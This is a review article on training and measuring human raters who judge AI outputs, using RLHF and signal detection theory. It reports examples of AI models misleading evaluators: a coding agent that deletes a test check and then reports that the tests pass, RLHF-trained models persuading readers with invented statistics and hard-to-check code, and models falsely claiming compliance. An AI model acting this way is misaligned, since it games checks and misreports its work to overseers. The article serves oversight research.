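# Training Human Raters to Detect Subtle Flaws and Deception in AI Outputs

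## What raters do and how their mistakes are measured

Raters are people who are paid to judge the outputs of AI models so that developers can train, test or review those models. Their judgments help determine what a model learns to produce. Raters approve some wrong answers and sometimes object to right ones, so training them to notice more flaws is one way to improve the models. Factories, airports and hospitals also employ people to find the few faulty items among many sound ones, and psychologists worked out decades ago how to measure how well such people do.

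### The work

Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Many raters have professional training. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* describes lawyers, doctors and PhDs who grade models' answers. Some of these recruits earn hundreds of dollars an hour, according to Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025).

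*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) uses internal documents to describe one OpenAI project. A contractor reads a prompt from a real ChatGPT user, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of the model's replies. According to the instruction guide, replies should show an understanding of the user's intent, give accurate help and have a clear, suitably warm style. A reply can therefore be wrong but still do well on the other qualities. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that some OpenAI projects include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the others' work.

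Raters judge answers to questions, code, summaries of documents, and the reports that AI agents write about their own work. An agent is a model that carries out a task with many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program. A rater who reads only the agent's report may get an inaccurate account of the work.

One main use of these judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first collects comparisons: a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. A separate model, the reward model, then learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, r. In a common formulation, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

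P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

where β stands for the rater's reliability. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, raters with a larger β follow the underlying ranking more closely; at β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. Finally the developer adjusts the original model so that its answers earn higher scores.

This procedure doesn't check whether an answer is true. Suppose raters compare a plain, correct answer with a fluent one that contains a mistake, and 60% of them choose the fluent one because they didn't see the mistake. With β at 1, the reward model fits those choices best by scoring the fluent answer about 0.4 higher, and training then pushes the model towards the mistake. Raters who choose at random only add noise to the scores, but raters who miss the same kinds of mistake do more damage because their errors all push the scores in the same direction.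 One contractor told Cox of sometimes choosing at random and at other times picking the worst answer on purpose, which training in spotting flaws won't fix.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for fluent wrong answers and for long answers among the common errors in data from human raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn that unreliable feedback can reward outputs that merely look good, such as misleading claims and flattery of the user's opinions. There is some evidence that training on human feedback makes errors harder for people to spot.

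### Errors, subtle flaws and deceptive outputs

A flaw is an error or omission that makes an output wrong or unsafe to rely on. Some flaws are obvious, such as an answer that adds 40 and 25 and gets 75, and a rater only needs to pay attention to catch them. But suppose a model summarises a drug trial and writes that the drug reduced deaths, when the trial found a reduction only in patients under 65. Nothing in the summary looks wrong. A rater will catch this subtle flaw by checking the trial, or perhaps by knowing that summaries tend to drop such qualifications and asking whether one is missing.

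A deceptive output leads the reader to a false belief because training rewarded producing that belief, or because the belief served the model's goal. For example, a coding agent asked to make a failing test pass might delete the line that checks the result, then report that all tests now pass. The report is true, but the reader wrongly concludes that the program works.

This definition depends on the link between the false belief and the reward, not on whether the model intended anything. That link may make deceptive outputs harder for raters to catch than ordinary errors. An ordinary error can occur anywhere, including where a reader will easily notice it, while training may have selected a deceptive output because it succeeded with earlier raters. Raters can seldom tell the two apart from a single output, so their job is to flag the problem, and determining its origin requires other evidence.

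The text alone may sometimes contain too little information for raters to judge it. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), from a small independent laboratory, describes ten volunteers who read 29 matched pairs of sessions. They tried to distinguish models that had followed an instruction about how to work from models that had followed it only in part or had falsely claimed to follow it. Their majority vote recognised none of the 15 compliant responses. Agreement among the volunteers was 0.13 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The author made the task hard on purpose, and ten people is a small sample. The volunteers withheld credit from models that had complied, a mistake more consistent with text that held little usable information than with gullible readers.

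Counting mistakes also requires a right answer, and experts do not always agree on one. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists failed to reach reliable consensus on whether AI replies about mental health were therapeutically appropriate. When experts disagree like this, nobody can say how many flaws a rater missed. The measures described below therefore need known-answer items, whose correct judgment the organiser already knows.

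### Visual search and perceptual learning

Research on people who rate AI outputs is young, and much of the evidence on how to train them comes from two older fields, visual search and perceptual learning. Visual search means finding a target among distractors, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase or a tumour in a scan. Perceptual learning is a lasting improvement, through practice, in telling things apart. For example, a beginner who has studied many X-rays can learn to see a fracture at a glance.

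These fields are useful here because their experimenters know where every target is and can decide how often targets appear, so they can count each kind of mistake and see what changes it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks contain a target. Flaws are also rare in a good model's output, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

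Rating AI outputs is only partly like screening X-rays. An X-ray shows the screener the evidence, however faint, but a false sentence can look exactly like a true one, and the rater may have to run code or look something up to find the error. A result from images is therefore a good reason to try a method on raters, but it is rather weak evidence that the effect will be the same size.

### Four outcomes and two numbers

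A rater who must flag or pass each item can produce four outcomes. Flagging a flawed item is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a sound item is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of flawed items that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items flagged. The miss rate is 1 minus the hit rate, and the correct-rejection rate is 1 minus the false-alarm rate.

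Neither rate measures skill by itself, since a rater who flags everything has a perfect hit rate. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, observe in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion.

Signal detection theory separates skill from suspicion. It assumes that every item gives the rater some amount of evidence that something is wrong: a date that seems off, a step that does not follow. Sound items give some as well, because true statements can be surprising. Over many items the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for flawed items further to the right. The rater flags an item when the evidence passes a threshold, the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, define sensitivity, d′ (“d-prime”),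 as the distance between the means of the two curves in standard deviations, and c as the distance of the criterion from the point where the curves cross. Both come from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has that proportion of the curve below it. Half the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.5) = 0; z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. A rater who cannot tell flawed items from sound ones flags both equally often, so the two z-values are equal and d′ is zero. A positive c means the rater needs more evidence than the midpoint before flagging an item and so flags fewer, and a negative c means the reverse.

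In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve people with teaching experience checked the scores that an AI judge had given to teaching videos. The researchers had replaced some of these with scores at least two points off on a five-point scale. The instructions told the raters that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify rather than copy, but they still caught only 44% of the planted errors. They also doubted 10% of the sound scores. Since z(0.44) is −0.15 and z(0.10) is −1.28, their d′ was about 1.1 and their c about 0.7.

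### A stream of 1,000 answers

Suppose a rater with a d′ of 2 checks 1,000 answers, 20 of which contain a flaw. Rearranging the formulas gives z(hit rate) = d′/2 − c and z(false-alarm rate) = −d′/2 − c. At c = 0, the z-values are 1 and −1, so the hit rate is 84% and the false-alarm rate is 16%. The rater finds about 17 of the 20 flaws but also flags about 156 of the 980 sound answers, so only about 10% of the flags are right. If c rises to 0.75 and sensitivity (d′) stays the same, the z-values become 0.25 and −1.75, and the rates fall to 60% and 4%. The rater then finds about 12 flaws and wrongly flags about 39 sound answers, so about 23% of the flags are right.

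| Rater | Flaws found (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Flags that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2, c = 0 | 17 | 156 | 10% | 84% |
| d′ = 2, c = 0.75 | 12 | 39 | 23% | 95% |
| d′ = 2, c = 1.95 | 3 | 2 | 69% | 98.2% |
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | no flags | 98% |

The rater who finds the most flaws ranks last on overall accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct. Someone who passes all 1,000 answers without reading them scores 98%, because 980 of them are sound. In one study, Jain and colleagues asked raters from the recruitment site Prolific to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, and the raters were right 75.1% of the time. That figure alone does not show whether they accepted false sentences or doubted true ones, and the two mistakes call for different training.

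Where should the criterion sit, then? Peh and colleagues give the standard answer. A rater should flag an item when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a flawed item as from a sound one (this β* has nothing to do with the β of the reward model), where

β* = (share sound ÷ share flawed) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

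In the example the first factor is 980/20, or 49. If finding a flaw matters as much as leaving a sound answer alone, β* is also 49, and for a d′ of 2 that corresponds to c = ln(49)/2, about 1.95. The third rater in the table has this setting and makes the fewest mistakes in total, but misses 17 of the 20 flaws. For c = 0.75 to be the best setting, the stakes on a flawed answer must be about 11 times those on a sound one, and for c = 0 they must be 49 times as high. Whoever runs the programme has to decide roughly how much a missed flaw matters before calling any rater too trusting or too suspicious.

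In RLHF comparisons, the rater picks one of two answers and has no threshold to set. If exactly one answer is flawed, a rater with a d′ of 2 who judges only by signs of a flaw will pick the sound answer about 92% of the time. Real raters also respond to length and tone, so the true figure is probably lower.

All these calculations assume that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal width particularly doubtful, and it is more doubtful still for AI outputs, because their flaws range from botched sums to missing qualifications, which probably spreads the evidence from flawed items more widely. If the widths differ, d′ will change somewhat when a rater merely becomes more cautious. Researchers can't detect this problem from flags and passes alone, but they can if raters also report how sure they are, say on a scale from one to six, because each step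 of the scale acts as a separate criterion.

Small counts also cause trouble because the z of 0 or 1 is infinite, so a rater who catches five flaws out of five has no finite d′. Peh and colleagues use a common correction that adds half to the number of hits and one to the number of flawed items, and does the same for false alarms and sound items. The correction can mislead when the numbers of flawed and sound items are very unequal. For the rater who passes all 1,000 answers, it produces a hit rate of 0.5/21 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5/981, which give a d′ of about 1.3 even though the rater may not have read any of the answers. On a test with equal numbers of flawed and sound items, the same rater would get a d′ of zero.

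### What training can change

Radiologists learned early that it is useful to separate the two numbers. In 1949 the radiologist Garland pointed out that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that this seemed mysterious until researchers traced part of the disagreement to different criteria. An instruction could address that part without making radiologists better at seeing abnormalities. They were to go through all the images with a low criterion, then re-examine the ones they had flagged with a high one.

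The same question arises with raters of AI outputs. Suppose the rater with a c of 0.75 takes a course and afterwards finds 17 flaws in the stream instead of 12. If false alarms have risen from 39 to 156, d′ is still 2 and only c has changed. The course has taught the rater to flag more answers, which a written instruction might also have achieved. If false alarms have stayed at 39, d′ has risen to 2.75 and the rater has become better at telling flawed answers from sound ones. A course may well have both effects, and an organiser who counts only the flaws found cannot tell them apart.

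## Building items with known flaws and finding out what raters miss

To measure d′ and c, an organiser needs a set of items, some known to be flawed and others known to be sound. The flaws have to be subtle, because raters already catch the obvious ones. This makes the set hard to build, because experts also have to agree that the flaws are real, and they are more likely to disagree about subtler ones.

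### Choosing the flaw types

The organiser starts by listing the kinds of flaw that would do most harm in the outputs the raters will judge. For a coding agent's reports, that might be a claim to have run tests that never ran. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) provides a useful starting list, drawn from errors put into models' answers to find out whether users' feedback helps models repair them. Entity swaps replace a name, number or software library with a related but wrong one. Omissions remove a detail that the answer needs to be correct or safe. In one example, an instruction to delete inactive accounts from a database loses the condition about inactivity, so it deletes every account. Other errors reverse causes and effects, or flip logical conditions such as "only if the user is an administrator".

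Omissions belong on almost any list of flaws to plant. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how six models explained moral judgments about pictures and found that omissions were the most common error. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, gives a likely reason readers overlook omissions: they have to recognise what is absent.

A list of flaw types may also help whoever checks the outputs. In a separate test, Park and colleagues planted errors in some explanations that they had checked, left others sound, and asked AI models to find the errors. The models caught 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the prompt described the error types. They flagged 20% of the sound explanations in both cases, so d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.6. When asked specifically about omissions, they caught 90% but also flagged half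 of the sound explanations, so d′ was lower, at about 1.3. People may not respond to instructions as models do, but testing this would take little effort.

Before writing any items, the organiser should choose one or two flaw types to leave out of training, so that a later test on them can show whether raters learned anything general.

### Natural and seeded flaws

A natural flaw is one that a model makes during ordinary work. It is realistic by definition, but somebody has to find it. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI-drafted hospital notes found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. At that rate, experts would have to read about 360 notes to collect 50 flaws, and about 2,500 to collect 50 inventions. Some of these flaws would also be open to dispute, because 58% of the notes physicians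 wrote by hand for the six cases left out the same details. The collection would also leave out any flaws the experts missed.

One way to make models err more often is to ask them about things that do not exist. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) did this with four chatbots in *Plausibility as Failure*, and one chatbot described a summit on AI and democracy in Brussels, with outcomes and references. The model produces the error itself, but whoever wrote the question can be certain it is an error because they invented the summit.

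Seeding takes even less work. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took answers by OpenAI's o3 and had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, make the smallest change that would introduce a given type of error and record what it had changed. Using four types of error, they turned answers to 500 technical prompts into 2,000 flawed ones. They then checked a sample by hand. Of 64 altered answers to technical prompts, 92% were actually wrong, but only 59% of 32 altered pieces of creative writing were, perhaps because a story may be just as good with a different name in it. Seeding works best on answers that can get a fact wrong or fail to work.

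The researchers assumed that o3's original answers were valid. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a rater test would use the unaltered originals as its examples of sound answers, so it can't make the same assumption.

The main doubt about seeded flaws is whether they resemble natural ones. An edit can leave traces, such as a total that no longer matches the figures above it, and raters who practise on edited text may learn to look for those traces. Two precautions are to make harmless edits to the items without flaws and to include some natural flaws of each type. If raters find the seeded flaws much more often than the natural ones, the seeded flaws are probably too easy.

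### How experts built and checked one collection

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built five datasets of long solutions with annotated errors for *FindTheFlaws*. Their methods varied by subject, and each dealt with a different source of doubt.

For questions in biology, chemistry and physics, a model drafted a step-by-step argument for a wrong answer, and experts, most of them with PhDs, improved it. The instructions asked for errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with time to search the internet, and for one clear first error that other experts would place at the same step. The experts had to change 165 of the 198 drafts. They also checked the sound solutions, which a model had rearranged into the same numbered format, and revised or rewrote 45 of the 191 that the researchers kept.

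To create the flawed programs, the researchers had a model insert a bug into each one and kept only those that then failed a test. Two programmers judged whether each program was sound or flawed, and had to support their verdict with either four test cases that the program passed or one that it failed. For 32 programs, they disagreed with each other or with the answer key, and a university lecturer in computer science decided.

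Law and surgery have no such tests. Experts instead marked every sentence of model-written arguments in those fields, and of arguments about the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The researchers labelled a sentence flawed if both reviewers objected to it, correct if neither did, and ambiguous if only one did. (The law arguments had three reviewers, and a sentence was labelled flawed if two objected.) About 18% of the 4,843 sentences were ambiguous. A rater test should leave such sentences unscored, because a rater who flags one may well be right.

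The medical exam questions caused the most trouble. The researchers chose 319, mostly ones that a version of GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and two clinicians worked on each for a median of 29 minutes. In 97 cases neither clinician chose the official answer. The clinicians or the answer key may have been wrong, or British and American practice may differ, so the researchers set all 97 aside. The later conference version, *FindTheFlaws* (2026), therefore counts 222 of 319 medical items as reliable, compared with 382 of 396 in the sciences.

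Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right. One clinician, who reviewed the whole set, agreed with the model on 69% of questions before the announcement and 58% after it. The other reviewers' agreement hardly changed. Since this information can change an expert's verdicts, it is safer not to tell the people who verify items how many are flawed.

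### Grading subtlety

Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked the model that planted each error to rate its difficulty for a general reader as low, medium or high. This takes no extra time, but the rating is a model's guess about people, and difficulty also depends on the reader. In a small pretest for *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), a programmer and two clinical psychologists looked for problems in a software specification without knowing that it contained planted errors. All three noticed an unethical surveillance feature, only the programmer noticed a security hole, and nobody fully identified a logical contradiction.

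A better grade of an item's difficulty is how often people similar to the intended raters find the flaw. Estimating this share takes a fair number of people. If 10 out of 20 find a flaw, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 72%, while 50 out of 100 would narrow the range to roughly 40% to 60%. With fewer people, the organiser can still sort items into easy and hard, and can pool items of the same type to see which types people often miss. Items that everyone solves add little to a test, and an item that nobody solves may be very subtle or have a wrong answer key.

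### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose a test contains 50 sound items and, unknown to the organiser, five of them contain errors. A perfect rater flags all five and appears to have a false-alarm rate of 10%. A rater who passes everything appears to have none. More generally,

apparent false-alarm rate = (1 − e) × F + e × H

where e is the share of "sound" items that contain errors, F is the rater's true false-alarm rate, and H is the chance that the rater catches one of the hidden errors. The damage is greatest for the best raters. If e is 10%, c is 0 and the hidden errors are as easy to catch as the others, a rater with a d′ of 1 appears to have 0.9, while a rater with a d′ of 3 appears to have only 2.5. A course that raised d′ from 1 to 3 would seem to have raised it by 1.6 instead of 2. Feedback from such a key would also teach raters to stop flagging real errors.

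Wrong answer keys are common even in well-known tests. *HLE-Verified* (2026) re-examined the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge for AI models. Of these, 668 passed unchanged, 1,143 needed revision, and 689 remained uncertain. Revising the items with a faulty question or answer raised models' measured accuracy on them by 30 to 40 percentage points. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language model, describes a similar audit of Arabic tests. For about half of the removed items, at least two judges cited an incorrect reference answer.

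One way to find such mistakes is to recheck the key wherever good judges disagree with it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this for statistics exams by re-reading the questions that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong answers in the key to a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. But disagreement doesn't prove the key is wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models had chosen the same answer against the key. An automated verifier checked 998 of these against sources and found the key wrong in 238 and right in 653.

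An organiser can do the same with raters and re-check every "sound" item that several strong raters flag. This won't reveal errors that all of them overlook, so experts need to verify the sound items at least as carefully as the flawed ones. Sound items take longer to verify because experts have to check every claim, whereas a single error is enough to show that an item is flawed. Two experts should do this separately, without knowing which items are labelled sound, and the organiser should drop any item on which they still disagree after discussion.

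The explanations that accompany the answer key need a separate check. In an audit for *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well models understand people from long conversations, only 7 of 1,533 reference replies were wrong, but nearly a fifth of the written reasons for the replies were wrong. Raters who read those reasons as feedback would learn faulty reasoning, even where the reply was correct.

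### Asking where the flaw is

Suppose a solution uses the wrong formula in step 4, and a rater flags the solution because of an unusual but correct number in step 2. If the organiser scores only the verdict, this counts as a hit. But the rater has missed the flaw, and a developer who acts on the comment will change the wrong step. Recchia and colleagues found many cases like this among arguments written by GPT-4. Their programmers read 648 arguments that correctly stated whether a program worked, and found problems in 323.

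Agreement on verdicts can also hide disagreement about reasons. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, compared how native speakers of eleven languages and an AI model judged the same 179 solutions to maths problems. The people and the model agreed almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (kappa 0.93), but barely better than chance on whether the solver had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it (kappa 0.09). *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found something similar. When an expert and an AI auditor both judged that a solution had taken an illegitimate shortcut, their kappa for the kind of shortcut was 0.21.

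People agree more with one another when they work from the same instructions. When a second group of native speakers judged Beesetty's solutions, the two groups agreed about the reason with a kappa of 0.66. The AI model's agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64 when it received the instructions the people had used. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from how Beesetty had asked the question, not from the idea of a reason being too vague to judge consistently.

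It still seems unwise to make raters choose a category, because half of the failures in Beesetty's data fitted more than one. It is simpler to have raters mark the sentence or step where the first error occurs and briefly describe the error. The organiser can then report separate hit rates for flagging the item and for finding the flaw. The marks can also reveal mistakes in the test itself. Beesetty traced one cluster of disagreements to the Bengali and Chinese translations of a problem, which had lost an essential clause. The reference answer no longer fitted the question, so the models had been wrongly marked as failing.

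### The 2024 experiment

Once experts have verified the set, raters can take it before training to show what they miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this sort. It tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers harder for people to reject. The models were small for 2024, with about seven billion parameters each.

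In the reading task, a model was given a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and two possible answers. It chose one and argued for it. Thirty-five people from the freelance site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. The correct answers, or gold labels, came from three to five readers who had no time limit. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write and run their own tests. The gold label was whether the program passed a full set of tests, 34 on average. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

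The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared the models' outputs before and after RLHF. They trained one version of the reading model with a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which resembled how the students checked programs.

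| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Wen and colleagues call these acceptances false positives because they count approval as the positive result. They are misses in the terms used here. The paper's summary gives the rises as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by about 60% in both cases.

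People approved the models' outputs more often, although the models did not become noticeably more accurate. Evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the reading answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. They had not become less diligent, since they still used the full three minutes on the reading task, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

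Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes set out to defend one answer but ended up supporting the other, and people noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics. The programs also became harder to read and failed in fewer of the ways that people usually check for. One program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full test suite.

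Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They inspected the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models never saw the passages at all. Under those conditions, a model can learn only to sound right. When they repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading behaviour did not appear. It was also absent when they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, so the cuts alone cannot explain the original result. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, since human evaluators also have limited information.

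The objection concerns how the models came to mislead people, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study. Whatever produced the arguments, people with three minutes and access to the passage accepted about two-thirds of the wrong ones. For a rater programme, that result matters more than the cause. The experiment can't establish how often ordinary RLHF produces arguments like these.

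It also gives a reason to be careful with seeded flaws. Wen and colleagues tried an automated detector that had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own models. People may not fail in the same way, but raters who catch planted errors may still miss the ones that training produced.

### More recent measurements

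Park and colleagues give the clearest figures by type of flaw. They had a model write explanations of moral judgments about pictures, checked that the explanations were sound, and then planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail in some of them. Two annotators confirmed the intended flaw in 95.8% of cases. Each of 800 online workers then read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

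The workers flagged 69% of the contradictions, 66% of the inventions and only 39% of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations. Pooled over all the workers, d′ was about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for inventions and 0.7 for omissions. The researchers acknowledge that some workers may have noticed a missing step but thought it too obvious to mention. An organiser who wants raters to report omissions should therefore say which ones count.

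Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not check the answers themselves. They showed high-school graduates eight difficult science and maths problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers. The last two columns of the table follow from the acceptance rates.

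| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 58% | 74% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The model's full reasoning | 54% | 75% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 51% | 66% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Arguments for and against | 47% | 68% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

People who saw the full reasoning had about as high a d′ as people who saw the arguments for and against. The table therefore doesn't really support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only those arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The groups differ more clearly in their criterion, because people who saw a one-sided argument or the full reasoning needed more evidence before they rejected an answer. With groups this small, any of these differences could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that every group did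 poorly, since even the best d′ in the table is far below the 2 of the rater in the earlier examples.

Students did no better in *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which used problems about digital circuits. On seven questions that no model had answered correctly, students labelled a wrong answer as right in 68% of their judgments. They were asked which model had given the correct answer, which may have encouraged them to pick one.

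None of these percentages will carry over directly to another programme. The participants were mostly not professional raters, half or more of the items were flawed, and the models that wrote the explanations and answers are now old. Newer models probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so a larger share of their flaws would be hard to spot. An organiser needs to measure a separate baseline under the time limits and with the tools that raters will have at work.

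### How fluency misleads evaluators

A study by Oliveira and colleagues helps explain how a careful reader comes to accept a wrong answer, which percentages don't. Three evaluators judged chatbot answers over three rounds without knowing which chatbot had written what, while two analysts compared their scores and comments with the answers. All of them were academic researchers. When an answer was fluent and well organised, the evaluators tended to fill its gaps themselves, resolve its contradictions and treat its speculation as reasonable detail.

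The evaluators also took length and references as signs of quality, even when the references were outdated, irrelevant or nonexistent. In one task, a traveller who wanted to see Japan's cherry blossom could go only in mid-May. A chatbot recommended three blossom festivals outside those dates and mentioned only at the end that most of the blossom would be over. The evaluators rarely reported such misplaced information. In another task, a chatbot correctly stated that a UNESCO charter on AI education did not exist, then listed changes as if there were something to compare, and no evaluator objected.

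Scoring each quality separately did not solve the problem. The evaluators confused correctness with depth, for instance, and often seemed to score an overall impression. Three evaluators are too few to show how common these errors are, but the errors fit what Wen and colleagues saw when invented statistics persuaded their readers.

Tone may also matter. Park and colleagues worded their explanations in a hedged, neutral or confident tone, and workers reported errors in 50%, 47% and 41% of them respectively. These figures appear to include the sound explanations, so confident wording may have made workers less able to see errors or only less willing to report them. An organiser can separate the two effects by writing a plain and a polished version of each item, flawed or sound, showing each rater only one version, and comparing d′ and c between the versions.

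## Teaching raters to see flaws through practice with feedback

After a baseline test shows which flaws raters miss, the next step is to have them practise on similar items and learn the answers as they go. Psychologists have tried this with many kinds of images, and novices usually improve within an hour or two, even on images they have never seen.

### Judge, learn the answer, repeat

Marris, Perfors and colleagues (2023) describe the simplest version in *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods*. A learner looks at an image, makes a judgment, such as whether a hip is broken, and immediately finds out whether it was right. The learner does this for a few hundred images. There may be a short introduction, but after that nobody explains any rules.

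Teaching through practice makes sense because people can often make distinctions they can't put into words. Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, give the example of telling men's faces from women's. Nearly everyone can do it by combining many cues that are each unreliable, but few people could write instructions for it. Chen and colleagues assume that practice changes how much weight the brain gives to each cue. By analogy, a rater who treats a long list of references as a sign of quality might learn to give it less weight and a missing condition more.

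Raters also need to learn what normal looks like. In *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues, 2023), 20 undergraduates practised sorting images of skin tissue into one normal and four diseased categories. Afterwards, they could tell normal from abnormal tissue at better than chance when they saw an image for only half a second. Part of this ability was related to how quickly they had learned the normal category. Practice should therefore include outputs without flaws because raters learn from them, as well as to catch people who flag everything.

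Raters seldom learn promptly whether their judgments were right. Neither do radiologists, whose feedback is often late or missing, as Marris and colleagues note. In *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019) report that radiologists misread about a third of abnormal images, about the same share as 70 years earlier. They suspect the cause is how hospitals choose and teach radiologists, so missing feedback may not explain the errors. Still, the figure is a reason to doubt that raters will learn to spot flaws just by rating many outputs.

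### Repeating examples or finding new ones

Known-answer items are expensive, so it matters whether raters can practise on the same ones more than once. Chen and colleagues tested this with hip X-rays. Each patient supplied one image of the broken hip and one of the sound hip, so half the images showed a fracture. Novices, mostly undergraduates, said whether each hip was broken. After a mistake, they saw the image again, with arrows pointing to the fracture if there was one.

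One group saw 320 images twice, and another saw 640 different images once. The two groups did equally well on a test with new images. Marris and colleagues report that a further group, which saw 640 images twice over two days, reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 94% for radiologists and radiology trainees. Similar novices had scored 56% before any practice.

Chen and colleagues also estimated that the five best novices in a group would match qualified radiologists after about 1,120 images, which takes 52 minutes. That estimate is weak evidence about a typical rater. The average novice never caught up with the experts, only five qualified radiologists took the test, and the researchers left out nine novices who had scored no better than chance throughout.

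Broken hips are fairly easy to see, so Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, offer a harder test, a task on which novices start with a d′ of about zero. Sixty adults judged 180 pairs of chest X-rays on each of four days. For each pair, they chose the X-ray they thought showed a tumour, learned whether they were right, clicked where they thought the tumour was, and then saw its true position. Some practised on 30 healthy and 30 cancerous images. Others practised on twice as many images but saw each one half as often. The final test showed one image at a time. The figures below are averages across the experiments.

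| Practice set | Viewings of each image | Final d′ on practised images | Final d′ on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 healthy, 30 cancerous | 24 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 60 healthy, 60 cancerous | 12 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both groups improved by about the same amount on new images. The group that practised on the smaller set scored better only on images they had already seen. An organiser who tracked progress on practice items would therefore have overestimated that group's skill.

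Another test helps explain the difference. When Sha and colleagues cut the tumour out of the images, people could still tell which practised images came from cancer patients, but they couldn't do this with new images. They had memorised accidental features of particular images, such as a slightly darker rib cage.

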